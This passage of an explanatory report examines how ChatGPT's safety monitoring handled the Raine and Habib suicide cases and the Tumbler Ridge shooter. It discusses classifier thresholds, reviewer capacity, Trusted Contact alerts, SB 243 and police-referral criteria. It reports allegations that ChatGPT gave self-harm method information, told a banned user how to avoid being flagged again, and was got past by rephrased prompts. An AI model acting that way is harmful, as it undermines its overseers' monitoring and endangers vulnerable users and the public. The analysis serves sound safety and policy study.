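The court has to settle several legal questions before the facts, including whether ChatGPT is a product, since product liability law doesn't apply to services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but a court in a similar case against Character AI allowed claims that treated the company's chatbot as a product. OpenAI might also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected by free-speech law or by Section 230, a US law that shields online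 services from liability for what others post.

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI separately, alleging among other things that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. As of 1 December, families suing OpenAI over deaths still did not know whether they could hold the company legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

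### How the flags and the referrals can both be real

Both sides' counts could be correct, because they describe different parts of the product. The 377 flags come from software that scores messages, while the 100 referrals come from the model's replies. On the day the family sued, the company explained its safeguards in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). For a user who talks about suicide, they worked roughly like this:

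| Part of the product | What it was meant to do | Who would learn of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Respond with empathy, withhold instructions and suggest a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK | Only the user, who already knows |
| Classifiers | Block answers that go against the model's safety training | Nobody, unless someone reads the records |
| Human reviewers | Review users who plan to harm other people | A small team, but OpenAI described no such review for self-harm |

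OpenAI trained the model to suggest helplines, so its referrals didn't depend on a classifier's score. A high score didn't have to change the model's next reply or bring in a reviewer. The model and the classifier could therefore both work as OpenAI designed them while flags accumulated without anyone seeing them.

If ChatGPT gave 100 referrals, each in reply to a flagged message, then 277 flagged messages got no referral. OpenAI says "more than 100", so the real number may be smaller. Fortune (2025) reported that the original complaint alleged ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. A reply can also give a helpline number and still include something harmful, so the referral count doesn't show how many replies were safe.

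A referral leaves the next step to the user. If a user has seen the same helpline nine times in a week, a tenth referral probably won't help much, but the repetition is a strong reason to involve another person. OpenAI could have detected this repetition without a classifier by counting its model's referrals.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened and chose not to. They point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and blocks some images automatically. These examples show that OpenAI could withhold an answer, which matters for the allegation about methods, but not that it had a way to alert anyone. That would have required reviewers, someone to contact and a rule for when to contact them.

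### Why scoring one message at a time misses a pattern

A message-level system gives each message a score and reacts if any one of them is high enough. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of a user's messages in one week, the system raises an alert when

$$\max(s_1, \dots, s_n) \ge 0.9.$$

A simple alternative is to count the messages that score above a lower threshold. For example, the system could raise an alert when at least ten messages in a week score above 0.4. The table shows both rules applied to an invented user whose messages gradually become more worrying.

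| Week | Highest score | Messages above 0.4 | Alert from the single-message rule | Alert from the weekly count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.58 | 4 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.71 | 7 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.66 | 12 | No | Yes |

No message scores near 0.9, so the single-message rule never triggers. The week's highest score even drops in the fourth week, when the count is highest. In the alleged Raine record, 354 of the 377 flagged messages scored 90% or less, so a rule with this threshold would have missed them. The other 23 would have triggered it if anyone had connected it to an alert.

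Counting an account's flagged messages also produces false positives, because harmless flags tend to cluster in the same accounts, as they do for people who work in cybersecurity. A novelist writing about a suicide or a student writing an essay on *Hamlet* might send ten messages that score above 0.4 in an afternoon. A high count is good evidence that the subject keeps coming up, but someone still has to find out why.

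The number of messages a person sends matters too. The lawyers allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If each chat was one message, 20 flags a week would be about 1% of his messages, and an average score over the whole week would hardly have moved. The share of messages flagged might also have stayed about the same, because flags and messages both grew roughly eightfold or tenfold. A system that tracks shares or averages could therefore miss the change, while a count of flags would show it.

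Counting flags can't help when the important message looks innocent. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of another teenager allege ChatGPT helped their son schedule a social media post to appear after his death. Scheduling a post is an ordinary request, alarming only in light of what the user said earlier. A classifier would have to read the request together with the earlier messages, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier reads an answer together with its question.

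OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could make ChatGPT too cautious, or not cautious enough, in several later conversations. The notes inform only ChatGPT's replies, so a separate system still has to decide whether to involve a person.

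### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. Neither admission was specifically about Adam Raine's conversations, and OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades.

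A long conversation is riskier even if the model stays equally reliable throughout, because the model has more chances to fail. Suppose a model answers 99.5% of risky messages safely and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is about 5% over ten such messages and about 85% over 377. OpenAI was describing a further problem, in which the model becomes less reliable as the conversation grows. To measure that, a tester has to ask the model the same question at the start of a conversation and again after hundreds of messages.

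Short tests can't detect either problem. On the day the lawsuit was filed, Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press report on a RAND study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots generally declined to answer the riskiest questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. The researchers did not test multi-turn conversations.

The family's lawyers compare two of OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o. In tests with single prompts, the model responded safely to every request for self-harm instructions. In tests with several turns, which OpenAI published alongside GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 73.5%. The lawyers take this as proof that the earlier tests hid a danger. The results show that a perfect score on single prompts is poor evidence about real conversations, but the newer test may also have used harder questions, so the number of turns may not explain the whole drop.

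*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, reports progress, with the company's latest models staying "over 95%" reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It doesn't say whether the 95% refers to whole conversations or single replies. If it refers to replies, and errors are independent, a user who gets 20 replies to difficult messages has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

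In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50%. A model that was already 95% reliable could not improve that much on the same test, so the new test, which covered conversations where the danger only became clear over time, must have been harder or measured something different. OpenAI gives no starting figure, so the improvement might have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The problem appears to have shrunk, but both announcements rest on OpenAI's own tests and don't show how often ChatGPT still fails in very long conversations.

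### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can now receive an alert when the system flags signs of acute distress. That same month, OpenAI began its disputed routing of emotional messages to other models. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards.

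Adults got a similar option on 7 May 2026, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works in five steps:

1. The user names an adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If OpenAI's monitoring later detects a possible serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
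3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice by email, text message or app.
5. The notice gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without quoting the conversation.

A flag leads to a reviewer, who can notify someone outside the conversation. OpenAI did not describe this connection in August 2025. The process can still fail if the user never names a contact, the contact doesn't accept, or the notice arrives while the contact is asleep. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if nobody responds, and it has published no figures on how many notices it sends or how many are false alarms.

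Alerting a parent about a teenager depends on their accounts being linked. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese teenager, died in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI never warned them. Published reporting doesn't say whether their accounts were linked to his. If they weren't, OpenAI may have had nobody to alert, which would be a gap in the design rather than a failure to detect the danger.

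### How much there would be to review

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These estimates show why it can't send every worrying conversation to a person, though OpenAI warned that both figures could change a lot as its methods improve.

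OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the October share still applied, that would be 1.35 million people a week. As with the earlier invented product, the table assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes for each case and can spend 30 hours a week on cases.

| What the reviewers receive | Cases a week | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
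|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in OpenAI's estimate, with no false positives | 1,350,000 | 112,500 | 3,750 |
| All flags from a classifier that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of other users | 10,200,000 | 850,000 | 28,300 |
| Only the most serious 1% of the people in the estimate | 13,500 | 1,125 | 38 |

The second row is the most realistic for a simple classifier, and only about 12% of its flags would be correct. A small team could handle only the third row, which assumes that software can already pick out the most serious cases. If the software picks badly, reviewers will never see the people it missed.

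The 13,500 cases in the third row come to about 80 an hour, which would keep about seven reviewers busy around the clock. Distress doesn't arrive evenly, so to meet the one-hour target OpenAI would also need spare reviewers for the busiest hours. Requiring users to name a contact reduces the load, because reviewers only need to consider a notice for those who have. If 2% of the 1.35 million had named one, reviewers would have 27,000 cases a week. For users who haven't named a contact, the model's reply remains the main safeguard, so its reliability still matters more than the alerts.

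### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, allows operators to offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

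SB 243 requires a referral but no follow-up. An operator need not employ reviewers, alert a parent or do anything different even after a hundred referrals. The law came too late to apply to Adam's death, but if OpenAI's account of its referrals is right, ChatGPT often did what this part of it now requires. The allegation that ChatGPT also gave information about methods would fall under the duty to prevent harmful content, so the referrals alone would not be a complete defence under a law like this one.

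The law also sets no minimum accuracy for detection, and it doesn't say whether a protocol should look at single messages or whole conversations. The annual count of referrals won't show how well detection works, because a high number could mean that many users are in crisis, that the classifier is oversensitive or that a few people keep getting referrals. It would be more useful to know how many different people received referrals, how many received them repeatedly and what the operator did in those cases.

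The law's scope is also uncertain. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits this description, although people also use it for practical tasks such as working on spreadsheets. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so the pharmacy's assistant would probably fall outside it, even though a customer might ask it about an overdose.

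### Privacy and too much intervention

Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. If they expect a stranger to read their messages, or a parent to receive an alert, some will hide their suicidal thoughts or move to a product without monitoring. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Trusted Contact partly addresses these concerns because users opt in, know in advance whom OpenAI may contact and can leave at any time. The contact doesn't see the conversation, but reviewers at OpenAI have to examine the case.

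The objection is stronger for teenagers, who may not get to choose. An alert to a parent could put a child at risk if the parent is violent or is causing the child's distress. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name another emergency contact, with their parents' oversight. That would help some of them, although a parent with a veto could still block the choice. Not alerting parents also has risks, because a parent who doesn't know can't help. Mathias Habib's mother said she was asleep in the same house and that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother".

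Critics of intervention can also point to mistaken notices, which may frighten a family, embarrass the user and make the next notice easier to ignore. Human review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers who have an hour to judge whether a stranger is in danger may disagree at least as often. A gentle notice that only asks the contact to check in is a sensible response to this uncertainty, because a mistake would then lead to little more than an awkward phone call.

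According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raine family is suing for mandatory age checks, parental controls and a system that automatically ends conversations when someone discusses suicide or self-harm methods. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in 2024 OpenAI instructed it to stay in the conversation instead, which they argue kept vulnerable users engaged. But ending the conversation may leave someone alone in a crisis, and it would also cut off a bereaved parent or a nurse with a legitimate question.

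ChatGPT could refuse to discuss methods of self-harm, however long the conversation gets, while still talking with the user and encouraging them to contact someone. If the user keeps asking, the product could show a fixed crisis message with a button to call a helpline, so that the referral no longer depends on a model whose safety training may have weakened. The family's lawyers might reply that even a safe conversation can become a substitute for human help. That is a reason to limit how long the model handles a crisis alone and to have a reviewer ready when it reaches the limit.

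## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account ban and the decision not to call the police

When OpenAI explained its safeguards in August 2025, it described no existing process for alerting anyone else to a user's risk of self-harm. It said that if a user threatened other people, reviewers could ban the user and the company could call the police. Two months earlier, it had banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, without calling the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself.

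### From the first flag to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was then 17. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

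OpenAI has not published the chats. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports how she later described them. She said she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario wasn't real.

Who decided against a referral is disputed. The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the attack that some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that no court has tested these allegations. O'Leary didn't say who made the final decision.

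On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. Some reports wrongly place all eight deaths at the school. The RCMP told reporters that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

| Step | What OpenAI knew | Who decided, and by what standard |
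|---|---|---|
| Detection, June 2025 | The account contained violent material | Software, with a threshold OpenAI has not published |
| Human review, June 2025 | What the flagged chats said | Reviewers, who applied the usage policy and the referral criteria |
| Ban, June 2025 | The user had broken the policy | OpenAI, under its usage policy |
| No referral, June 2025 | By its own account, it saw no credible and imminent planning | OpenAI; the lawsuits say its leaders overruled the reviewers |
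| Second account, until February 2026 | It had not linked this account to the banned user | Nobody, because the system for detecting returning users missed her |
| Contact with police, after the attack | The attacker's name, and then her second account | OpenAI, which gave the RCMP information on both accounts |

### What the ban did not stop

A ban is the most drastic fallback, because the product stops answering the user. The provider also can no longer monitor that user, unless it recognises them when they come back. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, refers to "various accounts", but OpenAI has confirmed only two in total.

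Mother Jones reported that she started using the second account soon after the ban and kept it for eight months. When she told ChatGPT about the ban, it reportedly explained why the material would be flagged and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. The reporter cites three unnamed sources and chat material he reviewed. OpenAI did not answer his questions. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) cautions that the article doesn't describe its sources, so its details need confirmation from the chat records.

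If the report is accurate, she learned from the ban notice that OpenAI had noticed her, and ChatGPT then helped her avoid attention. She also wrote on the second account that OpenAI had banned her and why, which was direct evidence of who she was. A monitor could look for such statements and compare them with recent bans for violence. It would also flag people who want to appeal a mistaken ban, so a person would need to review each match.

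According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT sometimes refused her violent requests on the second account, but she got past refusals by repeating or changing her prompts. Each refusal blocked only one response and didn't prevent her from trying again. Several attempts to get past refusals on the same violent subject would have been a better reason for review than any single prompt, but published reports don't show whether OpenAI's software flagged the second account.

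OpenAI could match accounts more aggressively, for example by device or payment details, but it would then sometimes ban a sibling who shares a computer. It could also restrict a dangerous user's account instead of closing it, as it sometimes does in Codex, and keep monitoring the user. But OpenAI would then be knowingly serving someone it considered dangerous, and its staff would have to keep reading the chats. A ban is usually the better choice. But the provider may not be able to monitor the person as well afterward, so it should decide whether to refer them to the police before it closes the account.

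### The referral threshold, before and after

OpenAI explained its 2025 decision not to call the police in a statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It said it referred users to police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It said it avoided over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

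OpenAI also faced public pressure against reporting users. When it published a similar threshold for reporting in August 2025, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were incensed to learn the company was scanning their conversations and might report them.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible. A user might now qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

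OpenAI's published standard for notifying the police has hardly changed. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted in April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company has changed what it accepts as evidence of such a risk. It also now says that it notifies the police when a case meets the standard, whereas in August 2025 it said only that it "may" do so. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

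O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may already have loosened its criteria before the attack. If it had then rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have referred this one in time. She didn't say whether it rechecked any. She also attributed the company's new view of the account partly to "continued learnings", which could include the attack itself. Either way, a company that lowers its threshold should recheck borderline cases it has already closed, because a banned user won't produce a new flag on the old account.

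O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes further limits that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. Unless somebody also reviews the case, ending a chat has the same weakness as a ban, on a smaller scale.

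### The response of governments and courts

Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and he and other federal ministers met its representatives on 24 February. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that the ministers later called the meeting "disappointing". Sam Altman eventually apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

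Most of the known legal action is in California:

- On 29 April, Edelson PC (2026), the firm that also represents the Raine family, filed seven federal lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman. The claims include negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting.
- On 2 September, people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, filed thirty more, as Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).
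- On 21 September, British Columbia announced that it had filed its own lawsuit. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI had refused to give it the chat records.

OpenAI denies the families' allegations and wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. It argues that the police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

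The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. A therapist must sometimes warn a patient's intended victim, but Bryan Choi, a law professor, says that under current law a chatbot has no such "special relationship" with its user. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports his view. It also cites Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University, who responds to the comparison by pointing out that therapists are trained to assess threats and held to strict legal standards, and that AI companies are not.

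The federal government said the Mother Jones article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). In November British Columbia's outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming Conservative government to continue the province's lawsuit and called for changes to Canada's Criminal Code (HeadTopics, *BC Attorney General Condemns ChatGPT Role in Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*).

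### What the flags could support in June 2025

Much of the evidence that now looks alarming did not exist when OpenAI made its decision. The attacker opened her second account after the ban. US prosecutors, who charged an alleged co-conspirator in October 2026, say that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025, and that in January 2026 she raised the idea of attacking her old school instead of a mall. No one could therefore have learned from the June chats that she would attack that school in February.

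The chats could still have justified concern about her. If Mother Jones is right, they included a real target and a named attacker, which is more specific than most violent fiction. Her claim that the scenario was invented didn't rule out a real plan, since someone hiding one would say the same thing as a novelist. OpenAI evidently took the chats seriously enough to ban her.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI would be proof that its reviewers recommended a referral to the police. They would have seen the danger without knowing what came later, so the company could not dismiss the criticism as hindsight. But the court would also need to know how often reviewers made such recommendations. This one would be much weaker evidence if it was among 500 that year, and almost none of those users went on to hurt anyone, than if it was among five.

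It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report. They already knew about her mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the attack. If so, a report from OpenAI in June could have been on file when the authorities decided whether to return them. A call could more plausibly have helped in this way than by leading to an arrest, since she may not have committed a crime by June. But it is uncertain whether this could have kept the main gun used at the school from her, because the police said in February that they had never seized it, while a later court filing claims that they had.

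### Whether the threshold should be lower

The imminence requirement is the weakest part of the old threshold. It measures how soon an attack might come, not how likely or serious it is. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a strict imminence test could have ruled out a referral even if OpenAI had been certain she would attack in February. Police, doctors or family also have more time to prevent an attack that is months away.

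Credibility is harder to relax, because most users who write about violence never attack anyone. Let $p$ be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, $e$ the chance that a report prevents it, $H$ the harm of an attack and $C$ the average harm and cost of a report. A report is worthwhile when

$$p\,e\,H > C.$$

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 accounts for violence every three months and ten of them belong to future attackers. These numbers are invented.

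| Threshold | Referrals | Future attackers among them | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Lower | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |

Lowering the threshold identifies three more attackers but adds 1,800 reports, or 600 per additional attacker. If reporting an attacker prevents the attack one time in five, the company has to make 3,000 extra reports to prevent one more attack. That is worthwhile only if an attack does over 3,000 times as much harm as an average report. A shooting that kills eight people probably does, if a report leads to a phone call or a quiet visit. It is much less clear that it does if a report sends armed officers to a teenager's home, because a frightened family or a nervous officer could cause a death over a false alarm.

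Police capacity matters less at the volumes OpenAI has disclosed. It reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, from a product with hundreds of millions of users. Police forces overall could manage even ten times as many, though a small local force might struggle with a few difficult cases at once. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals were justified or whether the new criteria led to more referrals.

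A ban can't by itself trigger a call to the police, given how many accounts a company may ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations (Anthropic, 2026), and most of these bans probably had nothing to do with violence.

Successful referrals don't necessarily support a lower threshold. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, relays a report from the German newspaper Bild about a man who described to ChatGPT how he intended to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation. If the report is accurate, the referral may have saved a life. But he made direct threats against an identifiable victim, so the old criteria might well have covered him.

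A better argument for a lower threshold is that the police may be able to combine a weak warning with what they already know. Suppose the chats alone suggest a risk of one in 1,000, and the police hold independent information that is 20 times as common among attackers as among other people. Together, they raise the risk to about one in 50. OpenAI couldn't make that calculation, because it didn't know about the guns or the earlier police visits. The gaming platform Roblox also had relevant evidence, a mall shooting game the attacker had made, but it removed her account only the day after the attack.

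The same reasoning can do harm. A police file on someone with a mental illness may be long only because they have often needed help, and this would make a mistaken report look more convincing than it should. Chinmayi Sharma also warns that biased monitoring software could flag members of minority groups more often. If the police treated each flag as new evidence, the bias would grow.

Privacy is partly a safety issue here too, because people who fear being reported may hide violent thoughts, as some would hide suicidal ones. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, accepts that protecting privacy is difficult but calls the failure to refer this user "a missed opportunity".

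These objections apply most strongly when there is a single threshold, below which the company tells no one and above which the police visit the user. OpenAI could keep emergency calls for imminent danger and send credible threats that give no date to a slower process, in which trained specialists check what else the authorities know before anyone visits the user. Some of the experts' proposals go further and would have an independent body assess threats and manage data sharing while protecting users' anonymity. This would take some of the decision away from companies, which have reasons to avoid bad publicity and to protect themselves from lawsuits.

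A slower process would also need records of more than one conversation. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat, since current technology can't reliably tell a crime writer from someone planning a crime. Because an early ban cuts that record short, a provider should save the relevant chats for reviewers before closing an account for violence, and compare new accounts with them for a limited time. It should tell users in advance that it does this and when it would pass the chats to the police.
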